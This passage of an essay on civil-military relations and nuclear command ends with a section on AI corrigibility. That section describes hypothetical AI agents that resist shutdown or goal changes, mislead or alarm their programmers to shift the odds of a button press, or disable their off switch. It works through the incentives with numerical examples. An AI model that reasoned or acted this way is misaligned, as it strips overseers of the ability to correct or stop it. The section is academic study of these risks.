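- **Minuteman crews later had a working code.** If Blair is right about the zeros, Strategic Air Command made a lock meaningless. Blair wrote that McNamara was outraged when he told him about it decades later. This suggests that the command had kept its civilian superior in the dark, which would be shirking even without a specific order about the code. It is the strongest candidate among these cases, but it depends heavily on Blair's account and on what McNamara remembered.

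### Seeing the war plan

Civilians find it much harder to judge a war plan than to count weapons or inspect locks. In hearings in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin told the Joint Committee that the Army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, including 106,000 for the battlefield. The whole American stockpile was then below 6,000. Gavin estimated that one field army might use 423 warheads in a day of intense fighting. The committee could see that the total was enormous, but it had no past war from which to judge how many warheads an army would use.

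The plan for a nuclear attack on the Soviet bloc was even harder for civilians to monitor, because they usually saw only summaries. Military planners at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha wrote the first unified plan in 1960. Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to examine it that November. Kistiakowsky concluded that the rules for how certain planners had to be of destroying each target led to far more destruction than the country needed.

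Such rules can hide a large decision. Suppose each weapon has an independent 70 percent chance of destroying its target. Two weapons aimed at the same target then have a 91 percent chance of destroying it, and four have a 99.2 percent chance. Attacking 1,000 targets therefore requires 2,000 weapons if civilians ask for 90 percent confidence, but 4,000 if planners use 99 percent. Someone who has approved "high confidence" may not realise that the phrase fits both standards.

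McNamara wanted the president to have choices short of a full attack. Lemnitzer warned Kennedy in September 1961 that carrying out only part of the war plan would be risky, but the military still revised the plan in 1962 to separate attacks on nuclear forces, other military targets and cities.

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on guidance for that revision, says the Joint Chiefs had told their staff not to mention a key planning document to civilians in McNamara's office, so the civilians did not know to ask for it. This is one participant's recollection, but it describes the kind of hidden information that the theory expects an agent to exploit.

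McNamara's options did not end the problem. Nixon found in 1969 that his choices were still huge attacks, and he did not sign an order for more limited ones until January 1974. The White House was probably responsible for some of that delay. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Policy*, which introduces a film history with interviews of McNamara and other officials, describes American nuclear targeting in the 1980s as "out of control".

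Civilians examined the nuclear war plan most thoroughly at the end of the Cold War, when Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney backed a review led by Franklin Miller, a civilian official who had studied the plan for years. Miller's team went beyond the summaries and examined how planners assigned weapons to individual targets. General Lee Butler, who took over Strategic Air Command in 1991, also wanted deep cuts, and thousands of targets came off the list.

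This history supports the theory's emphasis on hidden information. Three decades of broad instructions changed the war plan less than civilians expected, while close inspection changed it a great deal. But the inspection took place as the Soviet threat was collapsing, and the general in charge agreed with the civilians. Either better monitoring or closer preferences could therefore explain the change. Officers who faithfully followed vague instructions may also have produced the excess in earlier plans, which would make it partly the civilians' fault.

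Civilians did better when they controlled something they could count. In 1968 Pentagon analysts argued that even about 7,200 nuclear weapons in Europe were more than NATO needed. The Joint Chiefs rejected the analysts' assumptions and said they could not set realistic priorities for a reduction. Paul Nitze, the deputy secretary of defense, capped the number at its January 1968 level without having to win that argument. The military needed the secretary of defense's approval to exceed the cap.

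### When punishment comes too late

The disputes so far were about policy, so a president who discovered defiance could still respond to it. After an unauthorised launch, however, punishing the officer would not bring back the missile, and there might be no government left to hold a trial. Feaver justifies punishing one officer mainly by its influence on others later, which assumes that they and the government survive.

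The officer's own reasons for firing may also outweigh any penalty. In the earlier game, the military works when its expected loss from punishment, *d* × *q* × *L*, is at least as large as its gain from shirking, *g*. Suppose an officer believes that firing will save the country, and values this at 50. If the officer's loss from the worst punishment is 10, even certain detection and punishment would not deter the officer.

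A lock changes the calculation because it makes the attempt unlikely to succeed. Let *s* be the chance that an unauthorised attempt works. If civilians can punish failed attempts, the condition becomes

*d* × *q* × *L* ≥ *s* × *g*.

With *s* at 1 percent, the expected gain falls from 50 to 0.5, and the officer obeys if the combined chance of detection and punishment is at least 5 percent. Besides blocking the launch, a lock makes punishment useful again, because after a failed attempt the offender is still alive and there is still a government to punish him.

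Civilians have other ways to reduce the danger before anyone fires. Splitting authority between two people lowers *s* and puts a monitor beside each officer. Choosing officers who have no wish to fire without an order lowers *g*. Civilians can also punish small breaches, such as sleeping on duty or leaving codes unguarded. These breaches happen far more often than launches, and punishing one can still change how other crews behave.

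Punishment does not deter an officer who is honestly mistaken. A commander who wrongly believes that Washington has been destroyed expects praise for retaliating, so the threat of a court martial has no effect, however severe the penalty. A lock would still help, but a commander with predelegated authority must be able to fire without a code from Washington. Since monitoring has also stopped, the government then has to rely on the commander's judgement and professional loyalty, as Huntington did.

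### Shirking that endangers "always" or "never"

Most of the military resistance in these cases put "never" at risk for the sake of "always". Officers wanted bombs close to their aircraft, no locks on the weapons, and codes within reach. This fits Feaver's assumption that the military values autonomy and superiority in battle. Officers who expect to fight a war worry more that a weapon will fail than that somebody might misuse it.

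Shirking can also endanger "always". A unit might exaggerate its readiness, skip maintenance or coach its crews to pass a test. Such conduct may be more common than the historical record suggests, because the people responsible have strong reason to hide it and no nuclear war has exposed it. Civilians would miss it if they looked only for officers eager to fire.

Lapses that threaten "never" need different monitoring from those that threaten "always". An inspector can find an unguarded bomb or an open safe on an ordinary day, but a weak part or a badly trained crew may show up only in a test. Unannounced drills and dismantling warheads are therefore the closest civilians can get to checking whether the weapons would always work when ordered.

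Harsh penalties for one kind of failure can worsen the other. If crew members expect any fault with a lock to end their careers, they may quietly bypass the lock instead of reporting the fault. Their superiors would then believe that the weapon was both safe and ready, and could be wrong about both.

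## Objections to the agency theory, and orders that officers might refuse

The history of nuclear custody, locks and war plans mostly fits the agency theory, but much of it also fits a simpler account, that officers obey because they think it is their duty. Critics have also questioned whether anyone can measure shirking, whether "the civilians" are a single principal, and why officers would submit to punishment. These objections all treat the military as the source of danger, but a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons could also be one.

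### Duty or fear

Huntington argues that officers obey out of duty, and Feaver replies that intrusive civilians kept control throughout the Cold War. That is a good reason to doubt that obedience requires giving officers autonomy, but it doesn't show that officers obey out of fear, because a dutiful officer would obey an intrusive government too.

In the earlier game, an officer works if the expected loss from punishment, *d* × *q* × *L*, is at least as large as the gain from shirking, *g*. Let *h* be what the officer would lose in self-respect by shirking. The condition becomes

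*d* × *q* × *L* + *h* ≥ *g*.

If *g* is 4 and the expected loss from punishment is 2, an officer works if *h* is at least 2 and shirks otherwise. Feaver's theory can include *h*, because he counts honour among the military's preferences. But if researchers estimate *h* only from how officers behave, the theory can explain any behaviour after the fact.

The most useful evidence comes from times when officers had little to fear. The early 1990s support Feaver's theory, since officers resisted more when they expected less punishment. The custody dispute of 1948 is evidence against it. The services badly wanted the bombs, yet they accepted Truman's refusal almost three years before MacArthur's dismissal showed how defiance could be punished. But they may have had little choice, because the Atomic Energy Commission held the bombs.

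In *Four guardians*, Donnithorne (2018) takes a position between Huntington and Feaver. He argues that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have their own culture, and that officers act on its principles rather than on self-interest. Each service interprets ambiguous policy through its "own cultural logic", as *Principled Agents*, an article making the same argument, puts it. On this view, the Air Force planners who were asked for a way to slow a Soviet advance and proposed bombing the Soviet Union may have sincerely thought that bombing was the way to slow it.

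Donnithorne also changes the first step of Feaver's game. He thinks civilians and officers bargain over monitoring while they are still discussing the policy. Officers may accept a policy they dislike in return for "implementation slack", meaning looser supervision and more freedom in how they carry it out.

Jim Golby, an Army strategist, admires these ideas but doubts that Donnithorne has tested them. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians*, he points out that both of the book's cases predate 1987 and concern new arrangements for making the services work together. One of them, the Goldwater-Nichols Act, then greatly reduced the services' power, so their cultures may matter less today. Golby also rejects Donnithorne's claim that American officers only ever ask how to comply, since some try to avoid missions they consider unwise. And officers who are faithful to their service's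 principles can still serve the country badly if those principles are wrong.

### What counts as shirking

Nobody can identify shirking without knowing what civilians wanted, and civilians may not have known themselves. Donnithorne therefore asks how clear, consistent and feasible a policy was before judging how well the military carried it out. He doubts that it is fair to call an agent's failure at an impossible task "shirking". Sagan thought leaders had given the nuclear commands an impossible task. If Sagan is right, some accidents were failures to meet the "never" requirement but were not shirking.

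The best reply is to compare what the military did with instructions that civilians wrote beforehand. Kennedy's order of June 1962 specified which weapons needed locks, so an inspector could count the ones without them. A request for "high confidence" of destroying a target gives an inspector much less to check. The theory is therefore easier to test where civilians gave precise orders than on matters such as war plans.

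This partly explains why most tests of the theory compare a few cases. A statistical test would need many disputes, a defensible verdict on each and a measure of how much punishment officers expected. Coletta and Feaver compared limited uses of force from different technological eras and found support for their prediction that better monitoring leads to more bargaining. Swain uses the theory to argue that the military is more likely to shirk under Republican presidents. The claim is testable, but the best-known episode of the 1990s, the chiefs' resistance to Clinton, does not fit it.

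Surveys can test the theory's assumption that public support for a general makes punishment politically riskier. In 2013, when Obama was president, Kori Schake and James Mattis asked Americans how much a wartime president should defer to the military. Among Republicans, 34 percent said that the president should basically follow the generals' advice, compared with 9 percent of Democrats. By 2019, with Trump in office, a survey of 1,921 people found that 11 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats held that view. A general who defies a president of either party can apparently expect sympathy from the other party.

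### When civilians disagree

The theory is simplest when civilians want the same thing, but the president and Congress often disagree. *Hold Fast* (Curlee, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the House voted 215 to 208 and the Senate 50 to 48 to order American troops out of the war with Iran. The resolution did not have the force of law, and the war went on. The troops who kept fighting were doing what the president wanted, against the wishes of a majority in Congress.

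One way to repair the theory is to define the principal as whoever has the legal authority to decide the question. By that standard the troops were working. However, the law is often disputed, and somebody then has to interpret it. Courts sometimes do, as when the Supreme Court refused in December 2025 to let the president send National Guard troops into Chicago. But a court could hardly rule on a nuclear order in the few minutes before a launch.

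A second principal can improve monitoring while weakening punishment. Suppose that congressional inspections raise the chance of detecting shirking from 50 to 80 percent, but officers' allies in Congress cut the chance that detected shirking is punished from 50 to 25 percent. If punishment is a loss of 10 units to the military, its expected loss from shirking falls from 2.5 to 2, so civilians would have less control even though they know more about what the military does.

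### The guardianship dilemma

Feaver limits his theory to countries where the military accepts that civilians may punish it. A critic can fairly say that this assumes the hardest part of civilian control, because a general with an army could refuse to be dismissed. Still, Feaver's theory assumes less than Huntington's does. MacArthur, for example, did not want to carry out Truman's policy, but he gave up his command when dismissed.

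Where officers might not go home, a ruler faces the guardianship dilemma: an army strong enough to protect the government is also strong enough to overthrow it. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, built a formal model of this problem and found that the usual account of it is incomplete. Their game works as follows:

1. The ruler picks a general and gives him military resources, which cost her something. Let *S* be the army's strength, meaning its resources multiplied by the general's competence.
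2. The general stays loyal or attempts a coup. A coup costs him *c* and succeeds with probability *S*/(*S* + 1), where 1 stands for the strength of the ruler's own guards.
3. A threat of size *T* then arrives from outside the government. The general's army defeats it with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*). If the general's coup has failed, the ruler has to lead the army herself.

A general who is loyal and survives receives *b*, the benefit he gets from the existing order. One who has seized power and survives receives 1, and one who loses to either the ruler or the threat receives nothing. He therefore stays loyal when

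*b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*) ≥ *S*/(*S* + 1) × *S*/(*S* + *T*) − *c*.

The threat appears on both sides because a coup does not remove it. In Mali, officers overthrew the president in March 2012 and then faced the same Tuareg rebellion. A general who expects a dangerous enemy is less likely to live to enjoy power, but he would lose just as much by staging the coup.

McMahon and Slantchev illustrate the model with *b* = 0.25, *c* = 0.3 and a general 16 times as competent as the ruler. When the threat is large (*T* = 4), the ruler would choose a strength of 4 if she could ignore the risk of a coup. At that strength, the general expects a payoff of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 from loyalty and 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.1 from a coup, so he stays loyal and she can safely give him the full 4.

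If the threat is small (*T* = 1), the ruler would like an army of strength 3. But the general would then expect 0.19 from loyalty and 0.26 from a coup. To keep him loyal, she has to cut the army's strength to about 2.19, which lowers its chance of defeating the threat from 75 to 69 percent.

A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore always prevent a coup, though sometimes only by weakening her defences. This contradicts the common view that greater threats lead to stronger armies and so to more coups. It is partly consistent with Desch's argument that external threats make civilian control easier. But in this model the size of a known threat doesn't affect whether a coup happens, because the ruler adjusts the army to suit the threat.

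The result changes if only the general knows how large the threat is. The ruler then has to choose the army's strength before she finds out:

| Army's strength | If the threat is small | If the threat is large |
|---|---|---|
| 2.19 | General loyal, ruler survives 69% of the time | General loyal, ruler survives 35% of the time |
| 4 | Coup, ruler survives 4% of the time | General loyal, ruler survives 50% of the time |

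With these numbers, and counting the army's cost, the ruler should choose the stronger army only if she is about 96 percent sure that the threat is large. Coups happen when a ruler who chose the stronger army turns out to be wrong, because the general sees that the threat is small and has an army meant for a large one.

McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the danger comes from disagreement about the threat. The military usually knows more about the threat, so this is another case of the hidden information in Feaver's theory. Their conclusion also suggests that a government with its own intelligence about foreign threats can more safely keep a stronger army.

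The model is hard to test because nobody can directly measure how far rulers and generals disagree. Statistical studies have found that coups are less likely during wars and international crises. McMahon and Slantchev think their model can explain this, because a war leaves little doubt that the threat is serious. But the pattern could also arise because soldiers at the front have fewer opportunities to seize the capital.

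The model also assumes that anything that helps the army fight an enemy helps it equally in a coup, which fits nuclear weapons badly. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that submarines may be an exception, and missile submarines are probably the clearest one, since they add a great deal to deterrence but are of little use in a coup. Yet nuclear weapons might strengthen a military politically even if they are never fired, as Indian leaders reportedly feared.

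### The right to be wrong

Feaver's principle that civilians have "the right to be wrong" rests on accountability. Voters can remove a government that makes a bad decision but not the generals who overrule it. The principle covers unwise orders but not criminal ones. The Bulwark's *The Hidden Risks of Trump's Threats Against Iran's Power Plants* explains that American officers learn early in their careers that they must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. But military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal, so an officer who refuses an order risks a court-martial.

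This principle is harder to defend for nuclear weapons, because an election cannot undo a nuclear war. The president's sole authority does not make every nuclear order lawful. According to Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, most international lawyers would consider most or all nuclear use in the war with Iran illegal. But the article describes the launch system as "not designed to check unreasonable, irrational, or impulsive presidential commands".

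In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. In its view, a launch officer who wanted to judge the president's state of mind threatened the "always" requirement. An officer underground also has almost no information for making that judgment. But Hering had noticed a real gap, because every check he was learning tested only whether the order was authentic.

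The following year, when President Nixon was close to resigning over the Watergate scandal, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger reportedly tried to add a check higher up. In one version, he told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to consult him before carrying out the president's military orders. In another, he told commanders to check any nuclear launch order with him or with Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Executive Functions notes that historians still dispute what happened. If either version is true, an unelected civilian took part of the president's authority, and because he did it in secret, neither Congress nor voters could object.

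General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did something similar on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the Capitol. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported that he reviewed the launch procedure with the officers who would handle an order and told them that he had to be part of it. Milley later told Congress that he was not in the chain of command and had no power to stop an order, but that the procedure required his advice. His reported words could have been a reminder of existing rules, which the theory would count as working, or an instruction to wait for his approval, which would have claimed a veto that the law did not give him.

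Two generals publicly discussed refusing nuclear orders in November 2017, when Trump was threatening North Korea. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told a Senate hearing, where Feaver also testified, that the military would not follow an illegal nuclear order. When senators asked what would happen after an officer objected, he could not say. John Hyten, who then held the command, said he would tell the president that the order was illegal, and that the president would ask what would be legal. Just Security's *Can We Do This?* endorses Hyten's account of an officer's duty. But Hyten described a president who accepts the advice, and did not explain what he would do if the president repeated the order or went around him.

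### Refusing and delaying

Several people must act to carry out a president's launch order, and any of them might refuse. Suppose that there are five, and that each would independently refuse a reckless order 20 percent of the time and a justified one 2 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of them blocks the order is then about 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵) if it is reckless and about 10 percent (1 − 0.98⁵) if it is justified, and the latter is a serious failure of the "always" requirement.

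These invented figures depend on each person being able to tell the two kinds of order apart. The president's senior advisers might be able to, but a missile crew could not, and other crews can outvote one that refuses. Refusal is therefore most useful near the top, among people who know what is happening.

The harm done by an officer's delay also depends on whether the order is for a first strike or for retaliation. If an officer delays an unprovoked first strike by an hour, the president can insist, consult others or replace the officer, and the country has usually lost little. If enemy missiles are already on their way, an hour may be long enough for them to destroy the forces meant to retaliate. An officer who questions only orders for first use therefore does much less damage to deterrence than one who also questions orders to retaliate.

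### Parsons and Schake

In 2025 two scholars argued over whether officers may ever resist a lawful order. Graham Parsons wrote *A Politically Neutral Military Is Not Always Obedient* (2025) while teaching philosophy at West Point, the US Army's academy. He withdrew the article that January under pressure from the academy, and published it in May as he announced his resignation. Parsons argues that Feaver's account of the civil-military problem is incomplete because a democracy needs more than a military that can protect it and does not attack it. It also needs to prevent civilian leaders from using the military against the public. Greater obedience makes a coup less likely but makes such abuse easier.

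Parsons bases the officer's duty on political neutrality. Since American officers swear to support the Constitution and not a particular president, he thinks they may have to resist a lawful order to attack protesters or election officials. Personal disagreement with a policy would not justify resistance. Resistance could mean asking questions, raising objections, resigning, carrying out the order slowly or refusing it. He adds that officers who resist should accept any lawful punishment.

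That last condition answers part of Feaver's worry. An officer who refuses openly and accepts a court martial has disobeyed one order but left civilians' power to punish intact. Slow compliance, by contrast, is ordinary shirking in Feaver's terms. It usually works only if nobody notices, so it is hard to see how an officer could do it and also submit to punishment.

Schake (2025), in *Avoiding Praetorianism in Civil-Military Relations*, praises Parsons for resigning but rejects his argument. She thinks almost nobody in the military is qualified to decide which lawful orders damage democracy. In her view, officers who believe they know better than elected leaders what society needs are on the way to praetorianism, a term she takes from the Roman soldiers who came to decide who ruled. Her two tests of civilian control are whether the president can fire anyone and whether the military carries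 out policies it disagrees with. She argues that courts and Congress should deal with dangerous orders by making them unlawful.

Schake is probably right about ordinary policy. If every colonel could refuse a lawful order that seemed harmful to democracy, officers of different political views would refuse different orders. Her position is weaker when there is no time for a remedy. She wants the military to be inert when the Constitution is under attack, but troops who carry out an order against protesters are not inert. Congress would have to act long before an order to use nuclear weapons came.

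Both sides accept that officers must refuse unlawful orders. They disagree only about refusing lawful orders that threaten democracy, and about whether officers could recognise such orders reliably enough to justify the damage that refusal would do to civilian control.

### What troops say they would do

The University of Massachusetts Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* reports a June 2025 survey of 750 American veterans and serving personnel. When asked to imagine an order to take part in the nuclear bombing of a city, 44 percent said they would comply and 42 percent said they would refuse. The other 14 percent mostly expressed reluctance or said it would depend on the circumstances.

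Only 32 percent thought the president should keep unilateral authority to launch. Support fell by ten percentage points during the two weeks of the survey, as Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. If the researchers split the sample into three equal periods, chance alone could produce a gap of about eight points between two of them. The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

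UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80 percent of the 818 serving troops in a separate poll understood their duty to uphold the law even against orders. An experiment within the poll found that troops do not always apply this knowledge when they answer questions about specific orders. According to Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders*, 69 percent of those asked first about bombing a city said they would obey. Troops who had just answered questions about unlawful orders were much more likely to refuse. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law also raised their willingness to disobey such an order by 8 points.

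This suggests that training could change what officers do, which fits the view that norms matter as well as punishment. But the large difference between 44 and 69 percent shows how much the answers depend on the sample and the order of the questions. The questions also identify the target as a city, whereas a missile crew would generally not know its target or the president's reasons.

### The dispute since 2025

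Refusing orders became a political issue in November 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress released a video telling troops that they could refuse illegal orders. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth threatened the Navy pension of one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, and Kelly sued (*Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth*, The First Amendment Encyclopedia). People who talk about refusing orders may therefore now face punishment, as well as officers who refuse them.

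The war with Iran, which began with American strikes on 28 February 2026, made the nuclear question more urgent. In April Trump said the whole country could be "taken out in one night", according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Threats Cause Dilemma for US Officers*. There is no public evidence that he ordered or planned a nuclear strike. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war had increased the risk of a nuclear strike. By November more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent such a strike, according to Kyrylenko (2026), *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*.

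The administration has weakened the main source of advice on whether an order is lawful. Hegseth removed senior military lawyers whom he saw as possible "roadblocks". A former State Department legal adviser said in Axios' *Trump's Iran threats raise moral stakes for military members* (2026) that officers find it much harder to object once the Justice Department has approved an order. Executive Functions predicts that government lawyers would approve a nuclear order too. To refuse it, an officer would have to trust their own judgement of the law over the government's official one, which is close to what Schake fears.

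General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told graduating officers in June 2026 that the military answers "can we do this?" and leaves "should we do this?" to civilians. An article in Just Security argues that legality is part of the first question, so officers have to raise it. The article also says that Caine's legal counsel reportedly advised commanders to ask to retire if they receive an unlawful order. Retiring would keep a commander from committing a crime but leave the order to a successor, and in a nuclear crisis there would be no time to retire.

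The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, a bill before Congress, would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised it. The bill has no Republican cosponsors, according to *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, Resistbot's petition supporting it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Pentagon, by contrast, told the Senate in September that it was giving the president more nuclear options, according to testimony published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026).

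Such a law would largely settle the dispute between Parsons and Schake over first strikes, because officers could refuse an unauthorised one as plainly unlawful. It would not slow retaliation. But officers would still have to know whether the other side had attacked first, and a false warning could make an illegal first strike look like lawful retaliation.

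## Corrigibility and autonomy in AI systems

Officers who disagree with an order can obey, object or refuse, and developers of AI systems have to decide which of these their systems should do. The question matters most for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps, for example by running programs or sending messages. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes autonomy in its definition of such systems, meaning that people check on them much less often than they act.

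Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let its legitimate overseers correct it, retrain it or shut it down. It can conflict with autonomy, because a system that is good at completing tasks without help may also be good at getting around people who try to interrupt it.

### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

A machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without having a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90 to 100 percent, and nothing in the goal counts against doing so.

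The same reasoning applies to changing the goal. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces material from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a hypothetical system that values only titanium cubes. If its developers gave it another goal, there would be fewer cubes, so the change would be a mistake according to its current goal. This conflict is most dangerous when the current goal is wrong, because that is when developers would want to change it.

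Researchers dispute how far the argument applies to real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals. If it also values people's wishes, it has a reason to accept shutdown, so whether it does depends on what its goals are and how much weight each has. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that a set of theorems about what most possible goals would favour reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. Both objections are fair, since training does not pick goals at random. But developers cannot yet reliably check which goals a system has learned, so they cannot assume those goals will make it accept shutdown.

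### What a corrigible agent would do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask for more than obedience to a stop order. Their corrigible agent does four things:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
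4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds other systems.

They then study the smaller problem of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button. It should neither prevent nor cause a press, and any system it builds should obey the button too. If nobody presses the button, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

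Soares and colleagues argue that penalising deception and tampering would still leave an AI agent with a reason to search for forms of influence that the penalty does not cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

### Setting the reward for shutdown

Another remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down after a press. Suppose that normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, that shutting down after a press is worth *r*, and that there is a 50 percent chance of a press. By misleading its programmers, the agent can cut that chance to 10 percent, but the effort lowers the value of normal operation to 9. Its options are then worth:

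- Leaving the programmers alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *r* = 5 + 0.5*r*
- Misleading them: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × *r* = 8.1 + 0.1*r*

The agent does better by misleading the programmers if the reward *r* is below 7.75. Suppose the same effort could instead raise the chance that they press the shutdown button to 90 percent, perhaps by alarming them. That option is worth 0.9 + 0.9*r* and is the better choice if *r* is above 10.25. The agent therefore resists shutdown if the reward is too small and tries to bring it about if the reward is too large.

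Values of *r* between 7.75 and 10.25 avoid both problems, but this range shrinks as manipulation gets easier. If the effort lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range runs only from about 9.78 to 10.03. The range also shifts as the agent works. If a setback cuts the value of normal operation from 10 to 5, a shutdown reward of 10 gives the agent a reason to get itself shut down. Thornley (2025) calls the target a "knife edge" in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*.

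In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends building agents that seek their own shutdown. If such an agent worked out how to escape human control, it would use its freedom to shut down. An agent that cannot press the button itself might do something harmful so that its programmers will, but Goldstein argues that this risk of manipulation is not so serious.

A more refined method, utility indifference, keeps adjusting the reward so that after the shutdown button is pressed, the agent receives exactly what it expected to gain without a press. The agent then has no reason to give up any reward to change the chance of a press, or to keep the button useful. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing software to control construction machines. It would leave out a shutdown function if including one caused it the slightest inconvenience.

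Utility indifference also makes the agent plan as though the button will not be pressed. Suppose a coin toss brings the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, an average of 5. The agent can build a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. The agent now has a reason to cause its own shutdown after any bad news, even though the coin's odds are unchanged. Soares and colleagues concluded that no known proposal met all their requirements.

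### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changes the agent's goal instead of rewarding it for accepting shutdown. The robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

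- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who always chooses correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by deferring to the human, because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working.

If the human errs with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth

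0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. If the human is wrong half the time, deferring is worth 1, so the robot does better by ignoring the human.

More generally, let *p* be the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is good. Deferring is worth 10 × (*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10 × (2*p* − 1), so deferring is better when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong by acting.

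| Chance the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect human | Deferring beats acting if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

The flat error rate is a simplification, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err more often when less is at stake. Under their formula, a person who errs 12 percent of the time when the stakes are 10 errs 45 percent of the time when they are 1. With *p* at 60 percent, the robot would defer on the large decision and act alone on the small one. This division of labour is sensible, but real people may also err on the largest decisions, because those can be the hardest to judge.

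### What the game takes for granted

The robot defers because it is uncertain what the human wants. If it were sure, deferring to anyone who might err could only make things worse. Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly sure of what an adult wants would also deny the adult an off switch.

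Designers cannot solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to defer but eventually makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of available actions. The human's decision is also the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

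*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. The robot's incentive to defer therefore does not depend on one particular formula, but it is not guaranteed.

The most important assumption is that the robot is uncertain about what its goal should be. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction and is unsure what satisfies them. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it does not doubt the goal itself, which is mistaken.

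Thorstad is more optimistic, arguing that a request to shut down is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and that an agent that cares about people at all should take an emphatic request seriously. This is plausible for an agent with roughly good goals, but such an agent is also less likely to need shutting down.

### Deference as the only goal

In the off-switch game, a robot accepts correction only if it expects the correction to be right. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wants deference that does not depend on this expectation. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose systems whose only overriding goal is to empower a designated person, the principal, to guide and correct them. Such a system would point out its own flaws, ask for advice before irreversible steps and accept a new goal without resistance. In *0. CAST*, Harms argues that training corrigibility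 as one goal among many is probably a bad idea. He worries that the other goals would give the system reasons to resist correction.

Potham and Harms give examples that show how demanding corrigibility is. A system is not corrigible if its principal tells it to throw away all the food in the pantry and it donates the unexpired cans to a food bank instead. It is also not corrigible if it refuses the principal's request to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust.

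A purely corrigible system is therefore only as good as the person it serves. Potham and Harms want certified principals, audits, and technical limits on some harmful actions, no matter who orders them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a different way to build goals that accept updates, but warns that an update could turn a socially beneficial goal into one that serves private interests.

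Harms hopes that a nearly corrigible system would help its developers fix the remaining flaws. MIRI is less hopeful in its own material, which describes corrigibility as "anti-natural". Solving hard problems requires finding ways around obstacles, and the same skill works on a developer's restrictions. Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, thinks corrigibility would be a good property but doubts that developers can reach it by patching failures one at a time, because the visible failures might disappear long before the underlying problem does.

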